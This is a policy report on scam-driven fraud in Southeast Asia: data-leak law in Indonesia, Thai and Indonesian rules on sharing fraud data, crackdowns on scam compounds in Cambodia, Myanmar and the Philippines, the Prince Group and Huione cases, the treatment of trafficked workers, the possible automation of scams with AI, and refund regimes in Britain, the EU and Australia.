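On 28 October 2026 the coffee chain Fore told the ministry about a suspected leak that may have affected about 5.7 million customer accounts. According to *Kasus 5,7 Juta Data Pelanggan Fore Bocor, Komdigi Siapkan Sanksi* (Untari, 2026), the ministry is examining the case and has not decided who was responsible or whether to penalise anyone. The law allows written warnings, a temporary halt to data processing, deletion of data, and a fine of up to 2% of annual revenue. For a company with revenue of Rp1 trillion, the maximum fine would be Rp20 billion, or about 20 US cents for each of the 5.7 million accounts.

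It is unclear whether the ministry could impose such a fine for a leak in 2026. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners' *PDP Law Updates* (2026) explains that Regulation 33 has a six-month transition period and that penalties for breaking its requirements start on 16 January 2027.

If one of the chain's customers gets a call next month from someone who knows her phone number and claims to be offering a refund, she can report it to the police and to the anti-scam centre, which can block the number. She can also complain to the ministry, or sue the company if she can show that the caller's information came from its leak. That is difficult to show because she cannot see the company's security logs. A working data protection authority could demand the logs, and she could use its findings in court.

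Regulation 33 could also delay warnings about data leaks. A company has 72 hours to notify the authority and the people affected, but that period starts only once the company has established the leak with certainty and on reasonable grounds. If a forensic team needs three weeks to confirm an intrusion, criminals could call customers throughout that time without the company missing its deadline. The law firm welcomes the certainty this gives companies, which would otherwise have to send warnings about incidents that turn out to be harmless. An early, uncertain warning might be more useful to fraud victims, since it would require only some extra caution from them.

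The regulation gives more help to someone who finds a loan taken out in her name, as in the lender fraud that Group-IB investigated. She can ask the lender to show her the data it holds on her and correct any errors, and it generally has 72 hours to respond. The lender must first verify her identity, which is difficult when the dispute began with someone impersonating her. If its checks are careless, a fraudster could use the same request to obtain her file.

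Prosecutors can act without waiting for the authority. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners counted at least 23 criminal cases involving the 2022 law by March 2026. In one, the defendant misused personal data to reactivate a dormant account, and in another, the defendant used other people's identity information to create Telegram accounts and profit from one-time passwords. The law also sets a prison term of up to six years for falsifying personal data for gain in a way that may harm others. That offence could plausibly cover using a deepfake to open a bank account, though courts have so far relied mostly on an older law on electronic information.

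Banks are in a better position than coffee chains because OJK already supervises them, but leaks from other companies weaken their defences. A bank that verifies callers by asking for an identity number or date of birth may be asking for something criminals can buy. In October 2026 the ministry, the national cyber agency and the police were investigating the trade in personal data after the communications minister's own details had circulated. The ministry said the data was old (Prayoga, 2026, *Sebut Data Menkomdigi yang Beredar Data Lama*), but old data still works for fraud because identity numbers and birthdays do not change.

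A company that suffers a leak must notify the people affected and the authority, but it is not required to notify those people's banks. An authority that received every report could warn banks which kinds of data had leaked, so the banks could stop relying on them. In Indonesia the ministry would have to do this.

### Sharing fraud data without breaking privacy law

Data protection can also make fraud harder to stop. A bank that tells another bank about a suspected money mule is disclosing a customer's personal data for a purpose he never agreed to. If the bank needed his consent, he could refuse, and if he could inspect everything the bank held on him, he might learn of an investigation in time to withdraw the money. But the data may be wrong, and a person mislabelled as a mule can lose access to banking.

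Thailand resolved this conflict with a broad exemption in its 2023 emergency decree on technology crime. The data protection act does not apply when banks, phone companies and authorities collect, use or exchange personal data under the decree. Bank staff can therefore send an account number to another bank within minutes, without first working out which legal basis applies. Recipients may not pass the data on to people with no related duty.

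The government has relaxed data protection law for those who pursue criminals, which harms people whom a bank flags by mistake. An honest trader whose account received a mule's money could not easily use the data protection act to make a bank correct what it had told others about them. When Thai banks froze innocent people's accounts in September 2025, the Bank of Thailand provided the remedy. The decree's 2025 amendment did strengthen the law against criminals by adding penalties for people who trade personal data for use in technology crime.

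Indonesia has kept fraud data within its data protection law. A company can process data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest", and the official explanation of Regulation 33 lists crime prevention as an example. The company must assess whether the processing is necessary and weigh its own interest against the person's rights. It must also reduce and document the risks to that person.

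For a bank, this could mean writing one assessment for a whole type of sharing. It might send other banks only the account number, the holder's name and the amount, and ask them to delete the data if the suspicion proves wrong. If staff had to write a new assessment for each transfer, the money would be gone before they finished. The 2022 law also suspends some individual rights, such as deletion, for law enforcement and for the state's supervision of the financial sector, so a money mule cannot have his data deleted while police are investigating him.

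The Indonesian approach protects innocent people better on paper, because a bank has to consider them before it shares anything. It also exposes the bank to more legal risk, since a regulator could later disagree with its assessment, so a cautious bank may share less. Guidance on which kinds of sharing are acceptable would reduce that risk, but nobody has yet taken on the authority's job of writing it.

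The gap is wider when fraud data crosses a border. Under Regulation 33, Indonesia's authority will decide which countries protect data well enough to receive it, issue standard contract clauses for transfers to other countries, and approve corporate groups' internal rules for sharing data among their members. An Indonesian bank that wants to warn a bank in Singapore about a money mule cannot yet rely on any of these. Consent is a narrow fallback for occasional transfers, but a suspected mule is unlikely to give it. Police can still use their own channels, which makes those channels more important in cross-border cases.

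In a February 2026 trade agreement, Indonesia promised to recognise the United States as a country with adequate data protection. The agreement does not take effect in Indonesian law until Indonesia ratifies it, and Assegaf Hamzah & Partners argue that it cannot replace the data protection authority's own assessment.

### Guidance on faces, voices and AI training

Data protection authorities have published much more about AI in general than about cloned faces and voices. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission comes closest to addressing AI-enabled fraud in a 2022 guide on biometric data in security systems, which warns that someone may fool a system with an imitation of a person's features. In June 2025 the commission and the Cyber Security Agency told organisations to stop using national identity numbers as passwords or as proof of who someone is. This helps against impostors who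 know a person's number, however they obtained it.

Guidelines issued by Singapore's data protection commission in 2024 let companies train AI on personal data without fresh consent for some research and business improvement. The guidelines cover systems that make recommendations and decisions, not image or voice generators. Singapore's data protection act also has an exception for publicly available data, which may cover photos that anyone can see online. The Philippines' National Privacy Commission is stricter. Its December 2024 advisory applies the country's data protection law to the training and testing of AI systems, so developers need a lawful basis for the personal data they use.

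Indonesia's Regulation 33 requires a company to assess the risks to individuals before it uses new technology on their data, and its official explanation names AI and machine learning as examples. A lender that introduces AI face matching would therefore have to document what could go wrong for its customers, including the theft of their face data. The data protection authority is supposed to provide the detailed method for these assessments.

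Vietnam's new law bars social networks from demanding pictures of identity documents to verify an account, which leaves thieves less to steal. Platforms there can check a phone or identity number instead. Singapore's government, by contrast, has pushed Meta towards collecting identity documents from advertisers. Those checks make fake advertisers easier to trace, but they also create another collection of documents that criminals could steal.

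Authorities have acted most firmly against World, a project that presents its iris scans as a defence against AI impostors. Co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, World scans people's eyes so that they can prove online that they are human, and it has rewarded them with cryptocurrency. In 2025 the Philippine commission ordered it to stop processing Filipinos' data, partly because the payment undermined their free consent. Thailand's committee ordered it to stop collecting scans and delete those of about 1.2 million people.

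## What has been done about the scam compounds?

Rules on banks, platforms and personal data make fraud harder to commit, but they seldom reach the people who run it, many of whom work in scam compounds. According to the UN human rights office's report *A Wicked Problem* (OHCHR, 2026), at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in scam operations, and about three-quarters of the compounds are in the Mekong region. Since 2023 governments have raided compounds, cut off their electricity, sanctioned their owners and prosecuted a few of the people in charge.

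### How the compounds grew

Many compounds began as casinos. In the 2010s, mostly Chinese-run companies built casinos in Cambodian towns such as Sihanoukville and ran online gambling from the same buildings, taking bets from China, where gambling is illegal. Cambodia banned online gambling from the start of 2020, and the pandemic then kept tourists away. The owners still had guarded buildings with dormitories and fast internet, and criminal groups filled them with people who ran scams. *The AI Paradox* (Manantan, 2026) describes many networks as making this switch seamlessly. According to a Reuters report republished by DVB (2026), compounds have spread across Cambodia, Laos, the Philippines and the Myanmar-Thai border since the pandemic.

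The gangs recruit people with false job offers and often take their passports on arrival. One Bangladeshi man told OHCHR that he had to sign an 18-month contract promising US$200,000 in profit. Managers fine workers for missing targets and breaking rules, which adds to their debts, and some must pay thousands of dollars before they can leave. Guards beat people who try to escape.

Compounds also need to be shielded from the police. Loughlin (2025) writes that in Cambodia, politically connected businessmen owned the land, the state gave foreign operators citizenship and honours, and officials quietly dropped investigations. In Myanmar, militias control much of the Thai border, and the civil war has made it easier for scammers to set up there, according to monitors cited by DW. In Laos, a Chinese casino operator runs the Golden Triangle Special Economic Zone on a long lease. In the Philippines,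 scam operations could use gambling licences as cover. UNODC has concluded that large scam centres could not exist without some official complicity.

Finally, scammers need a way to launder the money, usually by passing it from mule accounts through cryptocurrency and back into a bank. The Cambodian group Huione sold several services for this.

### The Philippine ban on offshore gaming

In 2016, the Philippines began licensing offshore gaming operators, which ran online casinos for customers abroad. Police who raided one such site in Bamban, north of Manila, in March 2024 found hundreds of workers and evidence of scams. In July, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. ordered the whole industry to close by the end of the year. An October 2025 law made the ban permanent, so a later president cannot reverse it alone. In November 2025, a court sentenced Alice Guo, the former mayor of Bamban, to life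 in prison for trafficking people to work at the site.

The ban meant that a guarded building full of foreigners at computers could no longer pass for a licensed casino business. But some operators carried on without licences. OHCHR reports that a raid in Pasay City, Metro Manila, freed more than 400 people in February 2025.

The Philippines had an advantage over Cambodia and Myanmar because gaming was a small part of its economy and a change of president had brought in a government less attached to the industry. It also prosecuted a local official, which its neighbours have rarely done.

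### Power cuts and raids in Myanmar

The first large clearance in Myanmar was in Kokang, on the Chinese border, where rebel armies took control in January 2024 after promising to close the scam centres. China put many of the centres' operators on trial. OHCHR reports that a court in Wenzhou sentenced 28 people in September 2025, and calls this noteworthy because few governments have prosecuted the organisers.

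Thailand had less influence over the militias on its border, but it supplied electricity to the towns there. On 5 February 2025, it cut power, internet and fuel to several of those towns, including Myawaddy, near a large compound called KK Park. The abduction of a Chinese actor, Wang Xing, had recently frightened Chinese tourists away from Thailand.

About 7,000 people left compounds along the Thai-Myanmar border in just over two weeks in February 2025. A photograph in Radio Free Asia's *Amnesty accuses Cambodia of ‘gross failure’ to stop rampant abuses* (2025) shows an operation at KK Park on 26 February by the Karen Border Guard Force, a militia allied with Myanmar's army. The United States, Britain and Canada had sanctioned leaders of the militia in December 2023 for their links to the scam industry. In May 2025 the United States sanctioned the whole group, by then renamed the Karen National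 Army, as a criminal organisation. The militia therefore had reason to release enough workers to satisfy Thailand and China without shutting down the business.

After Thailand cut their electricity, the compounds ran generators and got online through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. In October 2025 Myanmar's army raided the KK Park compound, and more than 1,500 people fled into Thailand. SpaceX then said it had disabled over 2,500 Starlink devices near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. It could have done so earlier. The compounds' dependence on one foreign company gave outsiders a means of pressure that cutting the power did not.

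In August 2026 Thailand and Myanmar's military-led government agreed to exchange information and jointly disrupt the scam gangs' finances, according to DW's *ASEAN members closing ranks as cyberscam threat escalates* (2026). Myanmar's parliament had also voted for the death penalty for people who run scam centres. Neither step will have much effect in areas that Myanmar's government does not control.

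### The case against Prince Group

Prince Group was one of Cambodia's largest conglomerates, with interests in property and finance. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged its chairman, Chen Zhi, who was born in China and held Cambodian citizenship, with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. They accused him of directing compounds where people were forced to run cryptocurrency scams, and of mixing the proceeds with the group's legitimate income. Prince Group denied that it or its chairman had broken the law.

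On the same day, the United States and Britain sanctioned the group's network, with the American sanctions covering 146 people and companies. Such sanctions freeze assets in the country that imposes them and bar its citizens and companies from dealing with those listed. The United States also moved to confiscate about 127,000 bitcoin, worth around US$14 billion. By comparison, Cambodia's whole crackdown had frozen just over US$300 million in bank accounts by 31 August 2026, according to The Star's *Cambodia freezes RM1.2bil linked to online scams* (2026).

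Cambodia revoked Chen's citizenship, arrested him in January 2026 and sent him to China, where he was born, rather than to the United States, which had charged him. In June it extradited Liu Ren, whom Zhang (2026), in *Top operative of China-born tycoon Chen Zhi extradited from Cambodia*, describes as one of Chen's top operatives. Chinese police say Liu founded a group that ran gambling platforms aimed at Chinese citizens. In July, Chinese authorities added a charge of intentional injury against Chen that could carry the death penalty, according to Zhang (2026), in *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury*.

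The prosecution removed a man whom Cambodia had honoured and protected, and it probably would not have happened without foreign pressure. But American or Singaporean victims may learn little from a trial in China about where their money went, and the court is unlikely to examine which Cambodian officials helped him.

### Huione and the banks

Huione Group ran a payment company called Huione Pay, a cryptocurrency business, and an online marketplace on Telegram where sellers offered mule accounts, stolen data and money laundering. The marketplace held a buyer's payment until the seller delivered, which let criminals trade with strangers.

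The National Bank of Cambodia confirmed to reporters in March 2025 that it had revoked Huione Pay's licence. This was months before the American sanctions of October 2025, although OHCHR lists the loss of the licence among the steps that followed them. The revocation had limited effect at first because the company's branches stayed open. Huione Pay stopped customer withdrawals only in December 2025, leaving ordinary Cambodians queuing for their savings.

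In May 2025 the US Treasury proposed naming Huione a "primary money laundering concern", and it finalized the rule in October. The Treasury said the group had laundered at least US$4 billion in criminal proceeds between August 2021 and January 2025. The rule bars American banks from holding correspondent accounts for Huione. Banks hold these accounts with each other to settle payments, and a bank without access to them has great difficulty moving dollars. American banks must also take reasonable steps to keep Huione from gaining access through a bank in a third country.

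The American rule binds only American financial institutions, so Cambodia had no legal duty to follow it. It works because a bank in Bangkok or Singapore that handled Huione's payments would risk losing access to dollars. Cambodia is particularly exposed because people there use dollars for much of their everyday spending.

The rule does not stop transfers between cryptocurrency wallets. After Telegram closed Huione's marketplace in May 2025, many sellers moved to Tudou Guarantee, another marketplace on Telegram, in which Huione had bought a 30% stake. According to Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, Tudou wound down in January 2026, shortly after Chen's arrest, but similar marketplaces remained. Sophal Ear, a political scientist at Arizona State University, told DW that the financial networks that hide criminal money can outlast police efforts to dismantle them.

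Cambodia went further in 2026. Its central bank closed at least six financial institutions between January and early August, including three commercial banks that the United States had already sanctioned. In April, Cambodia arrested Li Xiong, a former chairman of Huione Pay, and extradited him to China. Closing a bank does more lasting damage to a gang than emptying a rented building, because a replacement needs a licence. But the central bank has acted mainly on banks that the United States had already named, which suggests that it is not finding them through its own supervision.

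### Cambodia's crackdown

Cambodia had raided compounds before, usually after bad publicity. On 4 July 2025 Prime Minister Hun Manet ordered a national campaign and warned officials that they could lose their posts if they failed to act. By the end of the month, the government reported raids at nearly 140 locations and more than 3,000 arrests.

In February 2026, Cambodia's government promised to eliminate the country's online scam industry by the Khmer New Year in April. In March, lawmakers unanimously passed Cambodia's first dedicated law on online scams, with sentences of up to life in prison, and it took effect in April, according to Chheang (2026), in *Cambodia’s crackdown on scams needs a concrete and durable strategy*. The government missed its April deadline and extended the campaign.

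On 28 August 2026, Cambodia's anti-scam commission announced the "complete eradication" of large-scale scam operations. According to the commission's figures in ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026), between July 2025 and 20 August 2026 police raided 624 sites, detained nearly 30,000 suspects and placed 3,477 of them in pretrial detention, and the authorities deported 58,266 foreigners.

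The deportation figure is hard to reconcile with an earlier one. The commission said in June that it had repatriated 18,864 people linked to scams between January 2025 and 24 May 2026, about 37 a day. To reach 58,266 by August, it would have had to deport nearly 450 a day for three months. The pace may have risen that much as the campaign grew, or officials may have begun to count people they had previously left out.

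Independent observers believe the claim is partly true. The Blue Dragon Children's Foundation, which helps trafficking victims, reported a drastic fall in calls for help from Cambodia, though they had not stopped. Mark Taylor, a consultant who used to run an anti-trafficking programme there, said there were credible signs that significant operations continued and still recruited foreigners. The government could settle some of the dispute by publishing a full list of the sites it raided, but had not done so by late September, according to CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026).

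In casino licensing, one part of the state can undo the work of another. By May 2026 the government had revoked or suspended 25 casino licences over links to scams. But in December 2025 and January 2026 its gambling commission had approved plans for at least 16 new casinos linked to known compounds, according to Amnesty International's *Falling Through the Cracks* (2026).

Critics also doubt that the campaign has reached the people who profited most. The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026) reported in October that police had arrested hardly any of the powerful people the United States has linked to the industry. One exception was Ly Kuong, a tycoon arrested in January after a BBC investigation. Chhay Sinarith, the senior minister who leads the anti-scam commission, replied in The Star's *‘The masterminds are abroad’* (2026) that the organisers, command systems and money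 flows lie outside Cambodia's jurisdiction. That is plausible for many of the gangs, which are mostly Chinese, but it is a poor defence for Chen, who was a Cambodian citizen running a large company in Phnom Penh, and it does not apply to local landowners.

The US$300 million frozen is also small compared with what the operations earn. The United States Institute of Peace estimated in 2024 that Cambodia-based operations earned more than US$12.5 billion a year from scams. If that is roughly right, the frozen money equals about nine days' income.

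### What happened to the workers

Amnesty International interviewed 73 people held in Cambodian compounds during the first ten months of the crackdown. It assessed that all of them met the international definition of a trafficking victim, but the authorities had recognised none as victims. Cambodia's 2015 guidelines tell officials to presume that possible victims are victims until they have investigated. Instead, the police often treated people leaving compounds as illegal immigrants, detained them and charged them for overstaying their visas.

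A young East African woman whom Amnesty calls Winta was trafficked at 16. In early 2026, managers at a compound in southern Cambodia told her and others that police were coming, then drove them across the country to another compound near Poipet, on the Thai border. A survivor said a car with military number plates led the way. Guards at the second compound beat Winta and handcuffed her to a chair. After ten days they left her at the roadside. Police arrived, photographed the group and threatened to take them back to the compound if they did not leave the area.

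Amnesty confirmed 86 compounds and found evidence that the state had intervened at 24 of them, though abuses continued afterwards at three of the 24. The other 62 may not all have been running undisturbed, because the count covers places that were compounds at any time between 2022 and 2026, and some may have closed on their own. Amnesty also acknowledges that police probably visited sites without its knowledge. Its research ended in April, before most of the deportations the government reports. Its evidence on how police treat survivors is stronger, because people held in 20 compounds gave consistent testimony, supported in Winta's case by photographs and her live location.

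OHCHR drew similar conclusions from a smaller group, 19 survivors of compounds in five countries. Several had seen police enter a compound and take payments from managers. Others said managers had moved or hidden them until the police left, because the managers knew about the raids in advance. OHCHR also cites observers who called some raids "performative", because the operations soon reopened or moved and found new workers.

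The Cambodian government denies that it has failed victims. Its information minister, Neth Pheaktra, said officials screen everyone and give victims shelter, medical care and help to return home. In April 2026, however, only one shelter in the country accepted people from compounds, and it had room for 100. Chhay Sinarith said that many suspected sites also contain homes, hotels and lawful businesses, so investigators need evidence before they can raid them. This is a fair reason for delay at some sites, but it doesn't explain why police threatened people who had already escaped.

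Treating workers as offenders also makes fraud harder to investigate. A worker who has spent a year in a compound knows the managers' names, the scripts, the software and the accounts that received the money. If police deport that person within days, investigators lose this information, and workers who fear prosecution will not volunteer it. In Thailand, however, some survivors went through a formal screening process that recognised them as victims and lifted their immigration penalties.

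Banks' anti-fraud measures harm some survivors. Managers forced them to open accounts or hand over existing ones, which the gangs then used to move stolen money. OHCHR describes a Thai woman who faced criminal charges over such an account after her rescue. Experts told OHCHR that people in her position can permanently lose access to banking. Rules against mule accounts therefore need to exempt people who acted under threat and give them a way to prove it.

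### Where the operations moved

Raids have moved some operations a short distance and others to different continents. The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026) reported signs that Cambodian compounds were splitting into smaller groups, some in residential areas. A small group in a house is much harder for police to notice than a walled compound. Its workers may be treated less brutally, or they may just be less visible to anyone who might help them.

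UNODC warned in April 2025 that the syndicates were expanding abroad partly as a hedge against further crackdowns, according to Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*. OHCHR lists scam operations in the Pacific islands, South Asia, the Gulf, West Africa and the Americas. In 2026 the Chinese embassy in Sri Lanka said that gangs displaced from elsewhere in Asia were trying to set up there. INTERPOL operations against online scams and cybercrime led to 651 arrests in Africa and 201 in the Middle East and North Africa, according to UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime research institute. These arrests alone don't show that Southeast Asian gangs had moved there, since both regions have their own fraudsters.

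A gang that moves must still find a new building, bribe new officials, replace workers and rebuild its links to launderers, and it defrauds fewer people while it does so. How long this interruption lasts matters more than whether the gang eventually reopens, but nobody has published a good measurement of it.

### What binds governments to cooperate

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) set up a working group on online scams in February 2024, through which members share information and train officials. The group has published recommendations, and ASEAN issued a guide to anti-scam policies in January 2026. Ministers adopted a declaration on law enforcement cooperation in 2023, one on online job scams in 2024 and one on cybercrime and online scams in September 2025. None of these measures requires a member to raid a compound, freeze an account or hand over a suspect.

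| Instrument | Is it binding? | On whom | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN declarations on scams, 2023 to 2025 | No | Nobody | Political commitments to cooperate |
| ASEAN plan against transnational crime, 2026 to 2035 | No | Nobody | Sharing intelligence and joint investigations |
| ASEAN convention against trafficking, 2015 | Yes | ASEAN members | Making trafficking a crime and protecting victims |
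| UN cybercrime convention, 2024 | Once it is in force | States that ratify it | Making listed cybercrimes illegal and sharing electronic evidence |
| US rule on Huione, 2025 | Yes | American financial institutions | Refusing correspondent accounts |

Even the binding trafficking convention gives survivors little protection from punishment. It asks states only to consider not punishing victims for offences directly related to their trafficking, subject to domestic law. In June 2025, ASEAN published a guideline that applies the principle of not punishing victims to people forced to run scams, but a guideline cannot change the treaty. Most countries in the region also lack a specific offence of trafficking people to make them commit crimes.

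The UN General Assembly adopted the cybercrime convention in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Its members must criminalize computer-related fraud and the laundering of its proceeds, preserve electronic evidence when another member asks, and staff a contact point at all hours. Vietnamese police investigating a scam could, for example, ask Cambodia to preserve a server's records that night, instead of waiting months while the records disappeared. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth state ratifies it, and far fewer had done so by the end of 2025. Signing alone does not oblige a government to carry out these duties.

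Human rights groups object that the convention lets states request evidence about any crime that carries a sentence of at least four years, which in some countries includes criticism of the government. States can refuse requests on several grounds, including a belief that they are meant to punish someone for their political opinions. This safeguard depends on the receiving state, so it offers little protection when two repressive governments cooperate.

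The main obstacle is that governments may be unwilling to investigate people close to them, and treaties would not change that. Asha Hemrajani, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told DW that ASEAN should sanction business groups linked to scams, as Washington does. ASEAN decides by consensus, so Cambodia could have blocked a measure against Prince Group while Chen still had the government's favour. Individual members can act alone, and Singapore had already done so when it arrested a woman over alleged links to the group. The FRONTIER+ network's direct police contacts are more useful for freezing stolen money than any of the declarations.

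### Would AI make raids pointless?

Scam compounds exist mainly because online fraud has needed a lot of labour. One argument is that if language models can hold the conversations, gangs will no longer need thousands of captive workers, and governments will have learned to close large compounds just as these stop mattering. Ojha (2026), who works for UNODC, writes in *Automation, Artificial Intelligence, and the Evolving Cybercrime Landscape in Southeast Asia* that automation is streamlining tasks that used to take significant manual effort and that it lets people with little technical skill commit complex crimes.

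Language models could greatly reduce the number of workers a compound needs. Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff in one compound division did the early, text-based work. In a compound of 1,000 people with the same mix, a model that took over nine-tenths of that work would leave about 220 people, who could fit in one ordinary building. Compounds had already cut some labour before language models were good enough to help. According to the American indictment of Chen, two of Prince Group's sites used 1,250 phones to control 76,000 social media accounts, or about 60 per phone.

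The remaining staff would still need somewhere to work, and the gang would still need phone numbers, mule accounts, launderers and perhaps a protector in the police. Arresting one of the remaining staff would damage the gang more than arresting a trafficked typist, because the remaining staff would be harder to replace. AI would therefore make raids that aim to remove large numbers of workers less effective, while sanctions, bank closures and the prosecution of organisers would keep most of their effect.

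Successful raids could also speed up automation, which cheap trafficked labour has held back. Each raid raises a gang's labour costs, since it has to recruit again and hide its workers, while running a model has become cheaper. Governments should still free people from the compounds, but they should expect the gangs to adapt, and should seize computers and chat records along with the buildings.

The gangs are still recruiting. UNODC has identified people from at least 80 countries and territories in the region's compounds, and operators increasingly look for recruits outside Asia as they expand into new markets, according to StratNews Global. A gang would have little reason to fly people in from Africa or Latin America if software had already replaced most of its workers. However, some gangs could keep recruiting for some time after the best-equipped ones had stopped.

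The clearest sign of automation would be fewer workers for each dollar stolen. Police could compare the number of people at each raided site with the number of victims in its records, and check whether one worker was supervising dozens of conversations that a model was writing. A drop in calls from trafficked people to Blue Dragon would not be enough evidence, because calls would also fall if compounds had closed or moved out of reach. If trafficking declined in every region where the gangs operate while losses stayed high, automation would be the most likely explanation.

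## How do Western approaches differ?

American sanctions did much to cut scam compound owners off from the world's banks, but an American who is tricked into sending money usually has no right to a refund. Britain has required banks to refund most such victims since 2024. The European Union is close to adopting a much narrower refund right, and Australia's new duties on banks, phone companies and platforms start in March 2027.

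### Britain's refund rule

Britain calls authorised transfer fraud "authorised push payment" (APP) fraud. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to refund people who were deceived into sending money from one British account to another, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank pays the refund, and the bank that received the money bears half the cost, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned. This gives the receiving bank, which opened the account the fraudsters used, a financial reason to look for mule accounts.

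The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities. It excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and most transfers between a person's own accounts. The whole loss can therefore fall outside the rule if a fraudster persuades someone to buy cryptocurrency first. Banks can deduct up to £100 from a claim, and can refuse it if the customer was grossly careless, for example by ignoring a specific warning. The regulator cut its planned cap of £415,000 shortly before the rule began.

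Victims whose claims qualified got back 88% of the money they lost between October 2024 and March 2026, or £316 million, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days. About three claims in ten did not qualify, some because they were disputes with a genuine seller.

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, gives a lower refund rate of 65% for the first half of 2026. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) explains that UK Finance's figures include international payments and larger companies, which the rule excludes. UK Finance also gives a figure of £316 million, but for the total that victims lost to APP fraud in those six months.

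### Did British fraud fall?

Frontier Economics found that the monthly value of APP fraud was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The value fell most at firms that previously had the highest fraud rates. One firm that had not belonged to a voluntary refund scheme told the evaluators that the prospect of paying refunds had led its chief executive to review its defences. The firm introduced new machine-learning models and began holding back risky payments, and its losses were about 50% lower than it had forecast.

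This is the best evidence so far that making banks pay leads them to prevent more fraud, but it is not conclusive. The rule applied to every firm at once, so the evaluators had no unaffected firms to compare against. Firms with poor defences might have improved them anyway, and some told the evaluators that they also wanted to protect customers and keep their trust.

UK Finance reports that losses from authorised push payment (APP) fraud rose by 22% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and cases by 25%. Its figures differ from Frontier Economics' partly because Frontier Economics counts a fraud when it happens, while UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the claim, and victims of fake investments may not notice for a year. But the evaluators collected their data in December 2025, so they could not have detected a new rise in 2026.

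Some fraud may also have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses from APP fraud sent to foreign accounts grew by £39 million between 2023 and 2025, more than half the amount by which domestic losses fell. Fraud through cryptocurrency exchanges also grew. Some of that growth would probably have happened without the rule.

Regulators in Singapore and Malaysia worry that refunds make customers careless. The British regulator sees no sign of this. British banks refused only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, but this is weak evidence, since a bank may find it cheaper to pay a careless customer than to prove gross negligence. The evaluation's finding that only 24% of consumers knew about the refund policy is more persuasive, because the rest can hardly have been relying on it.

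The evaluators estimated that the rule cost payment firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year in prevention, claims handling and administration. Subtracting this from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The calculation excludes refunds because they move money from banks to customers without changing the total loss.

Refund rates under the rule ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, although some of that gap comes from how firms recorded their cases. Banks object that they pay for fraud that begins elsewhere. According to UK Finance, 58% of APP cases in the first half of 2026 started on online platforms and 16% on phone networks, and each channel accounted for a third of the losses. The association wants technology and phone companies to help pay for prevention. Victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of the claims that qualified for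 a refund, so little of the refund money comes from the fraudsters.

### The European Union's new payment rules

Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. The Council adopted the text on 5 November 2026, and a parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. Most of the regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, so if that happens in January 2027, victims can rely on it from October 2028.

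The main refund right covers fraud in which the impostor poses as the victim's bank. For example, if a fraudster calls a woman from what looks like her bank's number and persuades her to move €20,000 to a "safe account", her bank must refund all of it if she promptly reports the fraud to the bank and the police. The bank has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal, and it must prove any claim that she was dishonest or grossly negligent. The right does not apply if the fraudster poses as a police officer.

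Other provisions could help her even then. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), a bank must suspend a payment when it has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud. If it does not, the customer bears none of the loss, whoever the fraudster pretended to be. The receiving bank must send money back when the signs of fraud are "clear and incontrovertible". Both banks must prove that they followed these rules. But an unusual payment does not by itself count as a reason to suspect fraud, so many disputes will be about what the bank knew.

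European lawmakers considered and rejected a right to a refund for every fraudulent payment. The regulation's preamble says such a right would be disproportionate and very costly for payment firms, and might make customers less vigilant. Britain's experience gives some reason to doubt that refunds make customers less vigilant. Refunds do cost payment firms money, though Britain limits the cost with a cap.

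Two provisions could matter in cases involving AI. Banks and courts can consider how new and complex the fraud was when judging whether a customer was grossly negligent, so a victim could point to the quality of a cloned voice. A completed security check also does not by itself prove that the customer authorised a payment. A Vietnamese customer whose bank says she passed a face scan would be in a stronger position under such a rule.

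The European Parliament succeeded in making platforms partly liable for fraud. According to its *Payment services deal*, a platform that knows about fraudulent content and fails to remove it must repay banks that have refunded the victims. The largest platforms must also reject financial services advertisers that cannot show they are authorised, much as Singapore's social media code requires.

The duty on platforms is narrower than the technology lobby group CCIA Europe suggested when it said the deal "sides with Big Banks and Telcos", as Finextra reported. If a fake investment advertisement runs for three days before anyone reports it, and the platform then removes it at once, the platform owes nothing for people defrauded during those three days.

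The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, with lighter duties for art and satire. Companies that provide generators must mark their output in a form that software can detect. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market more time to add the marks. Breaking either duty can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

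Fraudsters will ignore the duty to disclose. The duty on companies to embed a hidden mark is more useful, because a platform or bank could check a video for the mark even if its maker wanted to deceive. This check would miss fakes from open-weight models altered to leave out the mark, so a missing mark would not show that a video was real.

### Australia's Scams Prevention Framework

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, passed by parliament in February 2025, puts banks, phone companies and platforms under one law. According to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Australian Scam Prevention Framework*, firms must have controls against scams. If they don't, they can face fines and victims may get compensation. As in Singapore, a firm that does everything required of it owes nothing, but the Australian law also protects people who sent the money themselves.

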